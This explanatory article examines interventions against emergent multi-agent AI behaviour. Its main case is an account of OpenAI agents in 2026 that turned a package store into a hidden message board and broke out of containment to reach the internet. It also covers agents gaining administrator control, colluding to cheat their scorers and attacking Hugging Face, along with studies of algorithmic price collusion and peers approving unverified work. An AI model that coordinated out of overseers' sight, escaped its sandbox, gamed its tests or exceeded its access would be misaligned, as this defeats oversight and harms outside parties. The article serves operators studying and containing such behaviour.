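# Interrupting emergent behaviour in multi-agent AI: rollbacks, context resets and communication limits

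## Slow and fast emergence, and what each intervention changes

Emergent behaviour in AI is behaviour that nobody designed and that appears as a system learns or as several systems respond to one another. A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that act in the same environment and affect each other's results. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how conventions and norms can arise across a whole population of such agents from local exchanges between a few of them. Much emergent behaviour is harmless and some is useful. When it is harmful, operators can return a model to an earlier version, clear the text the agents are working from, delete files, slow or block messages, or shut the group down. These measures act on different parts of the system, so one that permanently ends one behaviour may only suspend another.

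An AI agent is a program that pursues a task by acting, observing the result and choosing its next action. In most current agents, a large language model chooses the actions by producing text, some of which the surrounding software carries out as commands, such as a search, an edit to a file or a message to another agent. Apart from some randomness, the model's weights and context determine what it produces. The weights are the numbers inside the network, often billions of them, which training adjusts and which normally stay fixed while the model is in use. The context is the text the model works from when it produces its next output, made up of instructions, messages, tool results and its own earlier output.

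The kind of training that matters most here is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards the actions that earned more. Nobody shows it the right answer, so it can arrive at a strategy its designers never considered. When several programs learn side by side, each one's reward also depends on what the others are doing, so their strategies can develop in response to each other.

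New behaviour can emerge because training has changed the weights (training-time emergence) or, while the weights stay fixed, because of what agents read and write during a run (in-context emergence). The same behaviour can arise either way, and economists have documented one case of each in nearly the same simulated market.

### High prices at two speeds

Two firms sell similar products and repeatedly set their prices. If each picks the price that is best for a single round, given the other's price, prices settle at the competitive level, which economists call the Bertrand–Nash equilibrium. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge more. Sellers can hold prices above the competitive level without communicating, and doing so earns them extra profit at the buyers' expense.

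Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, gave each of two simulated sellers a Q-learning program, one of the simplest forms of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table of estimates, one for each price it could charge in each situation it could face. A situation is just the pair of prices from the previous period. With 15 permitted prices there are 225 situations and 3,375 entries. After each period the program revises the one entry it has just used:

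$$Q_{t+1}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_t(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi_t + \delta \max_{a'} Q_t(s',a')\right]$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $a$ the price charged, $\pi_t$ the profit it earned and $s'$ the situation that followed. The discount factor $\delta$, set at 0.95, determines how much future profit counts, and the learning rate $\alpha$ determines how far one new result shifts the old estimate. The program starts by choosing prices at random and does so less often over time. Its table is far simpler than a neural network, but like the weights in a language model, the table's entries change during training and store what the seller has learned.

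Nearly all the sessions settled down, and they settled on high prices. Calvano and colleagues measured the extra profit on a scale where 0 is the competitive outcome and 1 is full monopoly profit:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

where $\bar{\pi}$ is the average profit per firm, $\pi^N$ the competitive profit and $\pi^M$ the monopoly profit. Across all the learning settings they tried, $\Delta$ lay between 70 and 90 percent. The programs had also found a way to keep prices there. If one seller cut its price, the other answered with low prices for a while, and then both climbed back. When the researchers took away the record of the previous period's prices, which makes such punishment impossible, most of the extra profit disappeared.

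Sessions took from about 400,000 periods to several million to finish, with an average of 850,000 at the midpoint of the researchers' settings. They counted a session as finished once neither seller's preferred price in any situation had changed for 100,000 consecutive periods. Even if each period lasted only a few minutes, they note, a session would take several years or more, although prices began to rise much earlier.

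Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put language models into almost the same market. A GPT-4 agent set prices for each of two firms, under instructions to maximise long-run profit that did not mention collusion. The agents could communicate only through their prices. In every period, each agent's context held the market results of the last 100 periods and two short files it had written the period before, one of plans and one of insights. The researchers tested two wordings of the instructions, running 21 sessions of 300 periods for each. Average prices over periods 251 to 300 were above the competitive level under both wordings. Total profits came close to the monopoly level when the instructions repeated that profit was the goal. Prices were lower when the instructions mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales.

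In February 2026 they repeated the first treatment with GPT-5.2, a model two years newer. The average price was 1.79, against a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92. Their profit figures work out to a $\Delta$ of about 43 percent, well below what the Q-learning programs reached.

Dividing 850,000 by 300 does not give a meaningful speed-up. Fish and colleagues chose 300 periods as the length of a run and did not measure when prices settled, whereas Calvano and colleagues waited for complete stability. GPT-4 had also had extensive training on other things before it entered the market. Still, high prices appeared within a few hundred periods during which no weight changed, so whatever changed during a run had to be in text.

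Fish and colleagues could test part of this directly because they could return a simulation to any earlier moment. They went back to early periods of finished runs, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, emptied its insights file and let it set a price. Over 3,024 such trials, prices were higher by about 5 percent of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting, inserted in the same way, lowered prices by about as much. The effect is modest, and emptying the insights file makes it slightly harder to interpret, but the opposite results for the two kinds of sentence are hard to explain unless the saved notes influenced the prices.

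It is less clear how much of the behaviour came from the notes. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) tried the same pricing prompts with a newer model, GPT-6-Luna, but abandoned the set-up as a test of persistence because freshly started agents had no competitive default to return to. If that is also true of GPT-4, part of the tendency was in the weights from the start, and clearing an agent's context would return it to a starting point already above the competitive price. Fish and colleagues leave open what in a model's training produces the aversion to price wars. Their experiment is therefore good evidence that high prices can appear without new training, but weaker evidence that the context alone sustains them.

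An operator can give language-model agents written instructions, which the Q-learning agent cannot take because its behaviour is set by a table of 3,375 numbers. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that sellers built on language models changed their pricing when given a plain instruction to avoid collusion.

### Four places where a behaviour can persist

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, sorts information by whether an agent carries it in its context, in an external store that it consults when needed, or in its weights. Removing a behaviour from a group requires a fourth category, because an agent's private notes and a file that fifty agents can open are both external stores but need different treatment.

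Behaviour stored in the model's weights is the most durable. Every copy of the model shares the same weights, so a behaviour learned in training appears in each new agent, even one with clean instructions.

The context is the most fragile. When a session ends, everything in it goes, unless something has copied it elsewhere.

An agent usually has its own saved memory, made up of files or database entries that the software feeds back into later contexts, like the plans and insights of the GPT-4 sellers. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of such designs, points out that coding agents can resume where they left off if they keep drafts and working files outside the prompt. Developers build memory in for this reason, but it also allows an unwanted habit to survive a restart.

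A shared store is any place outside the model where several agents can read and write, such as a message channel or a folder of code, whether or not anyone meant it for messages. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents left notes for one another that year as files in a repository. An agent that starts with an empty context and no memory can still pick up a behaviour from a shared store within minutes.

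The usual interventions affect some of these places much more than others. A rollback restores a model's weights from an earlier saved copy, called a checkpoint, and discards the training done since. A context reset ends an agent's session or clears its context, so that it continues from fresh instructions. A rate limit caps how many messages an agent may send or receive in a given time. Quarantine cuts one agent or group off from the others while keeping its state for inspection. A circuit breaker automatically stops agents or their communication when a measured quantity crosses a threshold, and is unrelated to the training method of the same name.

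| Intervention | Weights | Context | Own saved memory | Shared store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Return to earlier values | No change | No change | No change |
| Context reset | No change | Cleared | No change; the new session can reload it | No change; the new session can reread it |
| Deletion of stored files | No change | Keeps whatever the agent has already read | Cleared, if the deletion covers it | Cleared, if the deletion covers it |
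| Rate limit | No change | Old text stays; new messages arrive more slowly | No change | Old entries stay; new ones arrive more slowly if the limit covers them |
| Quarantine | No change | Old text stays; nothing new arrives from outside the quarantine | Kept for inspection | Contents stay; the isolated agents lose access |
| Circuit breaker | No change | Stays as it was at the stop | Stays as it was at the stop | Stays as it was at the stop |

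Rate limits, quarantine and circuit breakers, in the lower half of the table, control how text moves between agents or whether agents run at all. They erase nothing. Each measure in the upper half erases material from only one or two places, and the order in which operators apply them matters. If an operator deletes a shared file while the agents that have read it keep running, any of them can write it out again. If the operator resets the agents but leaves the file, the new sessions can read it.

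### Interruption and removal

If an intervention does not change the place where a behaviour persists, it can only interrupt the behaviour. Calvano and colleagues showed this in an experiment that was not about safety. They separated sellers that had finished learning and paired each with one it had not trained with. The extra profit fell from 85 percent to about 20 percent. But each seller had kept its table, and the new pairs regained most of the lost profit in less than a tenth of the time the original learning had taken.

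The evidence on language models comes mainly from Cahyono. Pairs of agents reviewed each other's code, and a rule allowed them to approve it only after seeing the other's complete work log. The message channel was far too narrow to carry a log, so the rule required them to reject the code, but the reward favoured approval. Once a pair had settled into approving each other's code, Cahyono saved its history. This produced 15 histories for each of three models, and Cahyono then resumed each history under different interventions.

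Stopping the reward and telling the agents it had stopped had little effect. Pairs still approved each other's unverified work in 56 percent of episodes with GPT-6-Luna, 100 percent with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 97 percent with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Replacing one agent with a fresh copy, with the reward off, ended mutual approval because the fresh copy always refused. The agent that stayed changed much less, and still approved in 73, 99 and 56 percent of its verdicts, in the same model order. When Cahyono wiped both agents' memories when the reward stopped, the behaviour ended in every history.

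Two other results complicate the rule. With the reward still running, all 15 DeepSeek pairs returned to mutual approval within five episodes of a full wipe, as fresh DeepSeek pairs do. So recurrence, the return of a behaviour after an intervention seemed to have removed it, does not always mean that the wipe missed some store. The conditions that produced the behaviour may have produced it again. And when Cahyono widened the channel so that complete logs could pass, the agents almost entirely stopped approving faulty work (2 errors in 135 cases), with their memories intact. Penalties had not reliably achieved what this change to the environment did. None of the main experiments then narrowed the channel again, so it is unknown whether the habit would have returned. The result also comes from a single game, whose designer knew the cause in advance.

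Interruption still gives people time to investigate. It can also end a behaviour that depends on constant communication between agents, because a behaviour dies out if each agent showing it passes it on to fewer than one other on average.

### How the two speeds mix

Adoption happens in an agent's context, when the agent takes up a behaviour it has seen in another agent's output. Some models do this more readily than others. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), agents worked on tasks where they could cheat, beside a peer that was silent, honest or openly cheating. With a silent peer, 78.3 percent of DeepSeek agents cheated. A message from a cheating peer raised this to 98.3 percent, and one from an honest peer lowered it to 45.0 percent. Two Claude models never cheated, although more than 90 percent of those agents read the cheating peer's message. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini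 cheated nearly every time, whatever the peer did.

*Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (2026) similarly found that the final answer on its classification tasks depended more on the model being influenced than on the model influencing it. Model ability also matters. *GlossoGen* (2026) looked for new compressed languages in teams of agents over 15 rounds. Teams built on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B developed very little of such a language in conditions where stronger commercial models did develop one.

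The most likely explanation is that training makes some models more prone than others to adopt what they read. These experiments don't show this, because the models also differ in size and design, and no experiment varied only the training of a single model. If the explanation is right, further training could cause a previously harmless message board to create problems, even if nothing was added to it.

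Behaviour can also move from context to weights. Fish and colleagues note that their agents' queries stayed out of the models' training data, so the sellers could not influence each other indirectly through training. They leave open how serious that channel might be elsewhere. A developer who trains on transcripts of agents at work may be training on habits the agents picked up from each other. Once a habit is in the weights, clearing every context and file will not remove it, and of the measures in the table, only a rollback changes the weights.

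## OpenAI's agent message boards, May to July 2026

In the spring and summer of 2026, agents at OpenAI repeatedly turned a service for installing software into a message board. Some did so during training, while their weights were still changing, and others during evaluations, when their weights were fixed. OpenAI accidentally erased the first board, and agents built another within three days. They used the new board to organise an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The first clean-up emptied a shared store but did not change the weights, so the case is a rough test of where the behaviour persisted.

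Most of the public detail comes from two reports published on 26 August 2026. OpenAI wrote one. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) wrote the other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, for METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report examines the agents' messages and reasoning.

### From a note to a message board

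OpenAI ran the agents in containers, computing environments intended to keep them apart from each other and, in many runs, off the open internet. The agents installed software from Artifactory, a commercial package store that OpenAI hosted itself. They shared login credentials that let them write files there as well as fetch them, which made Artifactory a shared file store.

On 12 May an agent in a training run needed a protein database file for its task but could not reach it. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file, and left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own. The agents' shared credentials already allowed them to leave notes, so the first board involved no hacking. But by 26 May, agents were using information posted there to exploit a flaw in Artifactory and reach the internet.

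Around that time, a team inside OpenAI saw an agent using the board and also saw instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI describes no intervention afterwards. The weights, contexts, any saved memories and the shared store all stayed the same. If no one intervenes during a training run, any reward an agent earns with the board's help can strengthen its habit of using the board.

The next warning came on 27 June, the day after agents gained administrator control of Artifactory. By then the board's users included agents working on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran the test without the filters that block dangerous requests in its products. A monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there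 was no need to stop the run, so again nothing changed in any of the four places.

Heavy traffic from the agents crashed Artifactory late on 4 July. On 5 July responders investigating the crash found signs of the break-in, took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They handled the incident as a security breach. The on-call responders had identified the board eight days earlier, but according to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet know that the board existed or that the messages were significant.

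### The rebuild and the second board

A rebuilt Artifactory came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that the switch to a fresh copy had wiped every message on the old board. This cleared the shared store, though by accident. Evaluations resumed on 7 July with new agents, whose contexts started from fresh instructions. Neither report mentions a saved memory that passed from one run to the next. Of the shared store, contexts, saved memory and weights, only the weights clearly carried over.

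The responders had also removed the shared credentials from new runs, blocked the routes agents had used in the break-in and restricted what agents could request. This seemed to work on 6 July, when three attempts to reach outside addresses failed, but by 00:06 UTC on 8 July an agent had reached a public website. The fixes did even less to stop agents from exchanging messages. Agents could post on the new board with only the minimal permissions they needed to install packages, and Wijk and colleagues understand that Artifactory is not specifically designed to keep users' activity separate.

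OpenAI dates the first message on the new board to 16:01 UTC on 8 July, about 63 hours after the rebuild. The recurrence was faster than that interval suggests, because some evaluations were on hold for part of it. The first agents in the data that Wijk and colleagues studied had started at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, 19 hours before the message.

The two reports differ slightly on the sequence. Wijk and colleagues found messages on one board by 17:00 UTC, and a second board, started at about 23:00, that became the main one. The agent that started the second board had worked out how to write entries about seven hours before it posted anything meant for others. OpenAI's 16:01 entry may therefore be one of that agent's tests, in which case the earliest message came slightly later.

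Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. About 700 of those 1,200 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

The three investigators who made these counts had unusually good access. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, working from a copy of the main board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They estimate that the agents in those transcripts produced well over 95 percent of the board's activity. OpenAI did not pay the investigators, but it supplied about $400,000 in computing credits.

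OpenAI set the investigation's review period as 26 June to 13 July and could redact non-public information. The investigators saw only one transcript from before the rebuild and did not examine training. They had too much text to read themselves, so they had to delegate most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The model made errors, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and their account of the wipe on 6 July relies on what OpenAI told them.

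### How the board outlasted its users

Agents used the board mainly to find ways of cheating. Many had concluded that their tasks were impossible, and they looked for a general way to fool the program that scored them. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this search, and that the agents were chiefly looking for clues about how the scorer worked. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online and posted them on the board. Over the next three days agents broke into parts of the company's production systems, where OpenAI reports that they ran code on 41 server workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

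Over 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board at the time joined in. Many recognised that this was outside their task, but that rarely stopped them. One agent reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

During those days, some containers reset by accident and without warning, returning agents to an earlier state. The agents lost their context and recent work, but their messages on the shared board survived. Agents began keeping copies of their notes there, and one later found messages it did not remember sending.

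Agents also passed work to one another through the board. About ten hours after the board began, an agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder posted its notes for the newcomer, which then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. After that, ending the founder's session would have removed very little of the work.

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that the analysis had identified as the attack's most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues could not establish why, but think an outside process probably ended the runs. Activity fell sharply, and Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. But nobody had removed the board. After 13 July, when most of the agents that had filled it were no longer running, another group of agents found it and adopted a method the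 first group had devised for signing messages.

### Leftover material and the shutdown

On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model, from the same family as the later GPT-6 Astra, found keys and code that earlier agents had left in readable parts of Artifactory. They used these to regain administrator control without having to work out the earlier break-in themselves.

An alert that day led responders back to ExploitGym. At 17:37 UTC they began stopping the active runs, 22 days after their colleagues first traced suspicious activity to the same evaluation. Hugging Face had announced its break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find evidence linking the break-in to its own agents until 20 July. From then on, OpenAI extended its measures to one place after another.

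| Date | What OpenAI did | Place it affected | What it left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19–20 July | Stopped active ExploitGym runs and blocked new ones | Contexts: the stopped agents' sessions ended | Weights and stored files |
| 20 July | Disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages | Shared store: agents lost access | Weights, and a copy of the main board for investigators |
| From 20 July | Blocked agents' access to Artifactory, then removed it from their environment | Shared store: agents lost the whole service | Weights |
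| By 23 July | Shut down the model family's workloads and locked the weights | Weights: unchanged but out of use | At least one checkpoint still running |
| 25 July | Ended training and inference for the internal model and models derived from it | Weights: no further training | What earlier training had put there |
| 29 July | Shut down a further checkpoint from the same family | Weights: this copy also out of use | The stored copies, under restriction |

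For 72 days after the first note, none of OpenAI's responses involved the weights. On 23 July, OpenAI moved the checkpoints to restricted storage and removed the available copies from where researchers had kept them, but it did not roll the weights back. This works like quarantine, except that it isolates a model instead of a running agent. The model keeps whatever it learned but cannot act on it unless someone runs it.

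Finding every copy of the model was harder than locking a single copy. By 23 July, OpenAI had reports that all workloads using the model family had stopped, but six days later it found the extra checkpoint, which was handling little traffic. It is similarly hard to find every part of a message board in order to delete it. The 311 repositories were spread across one service, and agents had also exchanged some files through outside sites.

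### Trained habit or repeated circumstances

OpenAI attributes the boards partly to training. It trains its leading models to work with other agents through a purpose-built collaboration tool. When it reviewed past training runs, it found rare cases in which agents had communicated through improvised channels while the tool was switched off, and training had then reinforced the behaviour. Typically, an agent wrote notes into shared infrastructure as a memory aid or to test the system, and agents that found the notes inferred that others were present. OpenAI thinks this behaviour carried over from use of the official tool and made a message board a more obvious idea during evaluations. The more serious kinds of unauthorised communication also became more common over one of the training runs behind the internal model.

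That model had also trained during the weeks when the first board was in use. If it learned the habit then, the rebuild failed because it cleared the shared store but left the habit in the weights. The order of events fits this explanation, but it would also fit if training had contributed nothing. When evaluations resumed on 7 July, large numbers of agents were again working in parallel, with a service they could all write to and tasks that many of them could not solve. As with Cahyono's DeepSeek pairs after their memory wipe, the same conditions may have produced the same behaviour again.

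The unsolved tasks are the best evidence for this alternative. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, OpenAI found 198 that no model had answered correctly in its internal evaluations. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other 700.

Some of this gap may reflect time spent working rather than impossible tasks. Agents with hard tasks worked longer, and agents that did more reasoning were more likely to join the board. Training is also a factor, because OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent, and it rarely gave up. An unsolved task is not always impossible, although the test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way.

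The two boards of 8 July also suggest that agents could arrive at the idea separately, since the founder of the second did not know about the first. As Wijk and colleagues reconstruct it, this agent learned that it could write to Artifactory and spent hours testing whether that would help it cheat. It concluded that its task was impossible, noticed that other agents were using the same service, and only then thought of asking them for help. The note of 12 May had come about in a similar way, when an agent that could not finish its task left a request for whoever might read it.

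The transcript doesn't show how likely an agent was to take each step, so it can't rule out an effect of training, even though an agent with a strong trained habit might have been expected to post sooner. Training could have made the last step, from seeing other agents' traffic to writing to them, far more likely than in a model that had never practised collaboration. Two founders with the same weights are also weaker evidence of independent discovery than two unrelated models would be.

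GPT-5.6 Sol could in principle provide that comparison. Its agents also used the board, and one took a credential from it to read protected data at Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 5 percent of the agents in the attack ran on Sol and about 95 percent on the internal model. Since Sol's agents took part, the behaviour was probably not peculiar to the internal model. Their involvement is only weak evidence about training in general, because OpenAI found improvised channels in the training of "some" models and does not say whether Sol was one of them.

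OpenAI also says that agents running the internal model started the July board, so Sol's agents may only have adopted what they read there. Joining a busy board is much easier for a model than inventing one. Comparing how readily each model joined would require the number of agents launched from each, which neither report gives.

Instructions also made a difference. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model breaks into systems outside its ExploitGym task. In early experiments, using the instructions and software from one of its commercial products could cut the rate to less than 1 percent of the rate under the sparse instructions OpenAI uses for research models. The test measured break-ins, and instructions might affect the use of message boards differently. Still, if different instructions can suppress such a closely related behaviour, it is hard to explain the events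 of July by the model's weights alone.

The most plausible explanation is that unsolvable tasks gave agents a reason to create a board and training made them quicker to think of one. The evidence for the first part is stronger because it comes from a large difference between tasks in the same evaluation. The second part depends on OpenAI's own review of its training runs, which Wijk and colleagues did not check. These events cannot show how much each factor contributed, because the rebuild kept both the weights and the unsolvable tasks.

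One useful comparison would give the same model an empty package service and only tasks it could solve. Another would give the original tasks to a checkpoint from before the collaboration training. Neither report describes such a run. While at OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues could not query the internal model, and OpenAI told them its own researchers could not either.

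## Finding where a behaviour is stored and how fast it spreads

Unlike the July rebuild, a planned test can separate the possible causes of a behaviour. An operator who has kept old checkpoints and logs can rerun the same task, changing one condition at a time. The operator also needs to know how fast the behaviour is spreading between agents, because that determines how long they can test before someone has to stop the group.

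### The four-cell test

The operator first needs a rule for deciding from the logs whether an agent showed the behaviour, such as messaging other agents outside the approved channel. The operator then tests two checkpoints, one from before the suspected training and one from after it, each in two kinds of context. A clean context holds only the instructions and the task, while an affected context also includes messages or work history from a run in which the behaviour had already taken hold. The operator runs each of the four combinations many times, with no further training, and records how often the behaviour appears.

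The table uses invented rates to show three patterns.

| Pattern | Earlier checkpoint, clean context | Earlier checkpoint, affected context | Later checkpoint, clean context | Later checkpoint, affected context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour in the weights | 2% | 4% | 60% | 63% |
| Behaviour in the context | 2% | 55% | 3% | 57% |
| Trained readiness to adopt | 2% | 8% | 3% | 70% |

If the behaviour is stored in the weights, the later checkpoint shows it regardless of context, so clearing contexts will not help. If it is stored in the context, both checkpoints show it after reading the old messages but almost never without them, so rolling back to the earlier checkpoint will not help.

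Trained readiness is easy to miss. From a clean start the later checkpoint looks as harmless as the earlier one, but training has made it far more likely to take up the behaviour once it meets it. An operator who tested only clean contexts would pass this model. The sign to look for is an interaction between training and context:

$$I = (r_{\text{later, affected}} - r_{\text{later, clean}}) - (r_{\text{earlier, affected}} - r_{\text{earlier, clean}})$$

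Each $r$ is the rate in one cell, so $I$ measures how much more the affected context adds to the rate after training than before. $I$ is 61 percentage points for trained readiness and 1 point for each of the other patterns.

The clean cells are useful only if their contexts stay clean, and a full shared store can contaminate them with old messages. Suppose the later checkpoint shows the behaviour in 45 percent of clean-context runs (another invented figure), which suggests the behaviour is in the weights. If the rate falls to 3 percent when the operator repeats the cell without the shared store, the weights alone were not producing the behaviour. But removing the store may also have removed the agents' only means of showing it, so a further run should give them an empty store. If the behaviour returns, the agents did not need the old messages.

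A real experiment in *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) comes close to the pattern of trained readiness. Models managed a simulated stock portfolio for profit while receiving messages that urged them to favour low-emission companies. GPT-4o-mini drifted away from the profit goal over 30 steps, while the newer models tested showed almost no drift from a clean start. When newer models took over one of GPT-4o-mini's drifting runs, Qwen3-235B and Gemini-2.5-Flash generally continued the drift, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the profit goal.

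These models differ in more than their training, but the experiment shows that a clean start can hide a large difference between them. When Menon and colleagues changed a model's instructions partway through but kept its history, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch to the new goal. A cell given new instructions but an old history therefore still has an affected context.

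### Harmful actions after an inserted history

In September 2026, Wu, Ying and colleagues at Tencent's Zhuque Lab published a larger comparison of clean and affected contexts in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*. Their benchmark, RogueHandoff-20, has 20 simulated jobs, such as releasing software, paying invoices and processing medical email. The agent has four tools in each job. Two look things up, one carries out a prohibited action, and one completes the job safely. The researchers counted harm only when a protected log showed that the agent's own command had carried out the prohibited action.

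To create affected contexts, they gave a malicious request to a modified Qwen model that rarely refused. They saved its history just after it issued the harmful command, before any result came back. They then gave this history to the agent under test as the work so far, with one new instruction, "Continue". The main results cover four routes, where a route is a model accessed through a particular provider's interface, with one run per job in each condition.

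| Route | Harm in normal tasks | Harm after a direct malicious request | Harm after an inserted history | Added by the history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% | 5 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% | 45 points |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% | 30 points |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% | 35 points |

Harm rose from 0–5 percent of normal tasks to 40–95 percent after Wu and colleagues inserted a history. But the history contains the malicious request, so an agent might just be obeying it. To check this, they also gave each agent the same request directly, with the same tools and target. Qwen carried it out in 90 percent of jobs, so the history added almost nothing. GLM-5.3 carried it out in 20 percent of jobs when asked directly and in 55 percent when it inherited the job half done. Seven of its 20 jobs changed from harmless to harmful, and none changed the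 other way. Testing that model only with direct requests would have understated the risk.

Inserted histories probably have a stronger effect than ordinary messages. They present the unsafe plan as work already under way, while a message is only another agent's claim or suggestion. They also end in a complete command, which seems to matter a great deal, and messages on a board seldom leave the reader with a command already half carried out. When the researchers cut the histories off at about 25, 50 or 75 percent, DeepSeek did no harm in 60 runs, compared with 85 percent for the full history. However, it timed out in 22 of those runs and left the other 38 unresolved, so the result doesn't show good judgement. GLM-5.3-Flash did harm in six of its 60 shortened runs, all among the 22 that ended in a complete command.

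The difference could also go in the opposite direction in a large group, where an agent may receive the same plan from dozens of others, whereas the benchmark gives it one history from one source. The benchmark also tests each model at a single stage of training, so it fills only the two cells for the later checkpoint and can't show whether training made these models more likely to adopt a plan.

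The clean results don't rule out occasional harm either. Wu and colleagues calculate that zero harmful runs in 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to 13.9 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Bringing that limit below 1 percent would take about 300 harmless runs in a row. Even much lower rates matter in a large group. If one run in 10,000 produces the behaviour unprompted, the chance of at least one case in 20,000 independent runs is about 86 percent. Operators of large systems should therefore expect a first case eventually and plan for what happens when other agents see it.

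### Whether one case leads to more

Epidemiologists estimate how many further cases each case of a disease causes. Wu and colleagues apply the same idea to agents, and its simplest form is

$$R = c \times p \times D$$

A source is anything that shows the behaviour to other agents, whether a running agent, a post or a file. If $c$ agents encounter a source each hour, each adopts the behaviour with probability $p$, and the source stays readable for $D$ hours, then on average $R = cpD$ agents adopt the behaviour from it. If each of them becomes one new source, the behaviour spreads when $R$ is above 1 and dies out when it is below 1.

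Suppose an affected agent contacts four others an hour, 40 percent of them adopt the behaviour, and the agent's session lasts two hours. Then $R = 4 \times 0.4 \times 2 = 3.2$. The operator could end sessions after half an hour or limit each agent to one contact an hour. The table compares these measures using the same invented figures. Its last column assumes that sources disappear at random after an average of $D$ hours, so the number of sources grows or shrinks at a rate of $cp - 1/D$ per hour.

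| Situation | $c$ | $p$ | $D$ | $R$ | Number of sources at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 4 | 0.4 | 2 | 3.2 | Doubles every 38 minutes |
| Shorter sessions | 4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | Halves every 1.7 hours |
| Fewer contacts | 1 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.8 | Halves every 6.9 hours |
| Both measures | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Halves every 26 minutes |
| Post readable for 48 hours | 4 | 0.4 | 48 | 76.8 | Doubles every 26 minutes |

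Shortening sessions and limiting contacts reduce $R$ to the same value, but shorter sessions end the spread about four times as fast because they also remove the existing sources sooner. Combining the two also reduces the total number of cases. When $R$ is below 1, one initial case leads to an average of $1/(1-R)$ cases, including itself. That is 5 cases when $R$ is 0.8 and 1.25 when $R$ is 0.2, a large difference for an operator who has to inspect every affected agent.

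Neither measure is enough if agents also write the behaviour into a shared store. A post that stays readable for 48 hours has an $R$ of 76.8, even if the operator ends its author's session after half an hour. Deleting the post is much easier than bringing $R$ below 1 by restricting access, since with the same chance of adoption the operator would have to limit the post to fewer than one reader every 19 hours.

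Experiments with written files show the same problem. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tested text designed to spread between AI assistants through documents that their users exchange. In one simulated group of 30 assistants, a single file kept affecting new readers for 41 time steps, and 22 of the 30 cases traced back to it. The spread could stall for more than 20 steps and then resume, because the files were still circulating. *Mind Viruses* (2026) studied ideas that spread through ordinary messages between agents, and also found that files carried the ideas through context resets. The ideas did not spread to agents that had been explicitly warned about self-spreading ideas, so a plain instruction may reduce $p$.

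Operators can estimate all three quantities from logs that record which agent opened which file and what it did next. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, 18 to 55 percent of an unaffected assistant's reads were of affected files, depending on the model, and 69 to 100 percent of those reads led to adoption. Spread in those simulations therefore depended mainly on how often assistants encountered the text. The adoption rates are probably higher than they would be for a habit that arose by accident, because the researchers had optimised the text to spread.

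### Where the formula breaks down

The formula assumes every contact has the same chance of causing adoption. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) measured that chance in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*. They told an agent how many of its ten peers accepted a claim, such as a forecast of the next day's temperature, and recorded how likely the agent was to accept it too. The probability followed an S-shaped curve, low at first and then rising steeply as more peers accepted the claim. An agent had a 50 percent chance of accepting a plausible claim when three expert peers accepted it, but it took about nine peers if they were unreliable.

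With a curve like that, an $R$ estimated from one isolated source could be close to zero even though a few sources together set off rapid spread. Spread also depends on who talks to whom. In simulated groups of 30, an average of 67 percent of agents ended up believing a claim when their contacts formed tight clusters, compared with 43 percent when the same number of contacts were mostly random. Banerjee and Moghaddas then added agents that never gave up the claim and gradually removed them. Once the whole group had accepted the claim, it continued to do so after those agents were gone. Reducing $R$ below 1 at that stage would not make agents give up a belief they already held.

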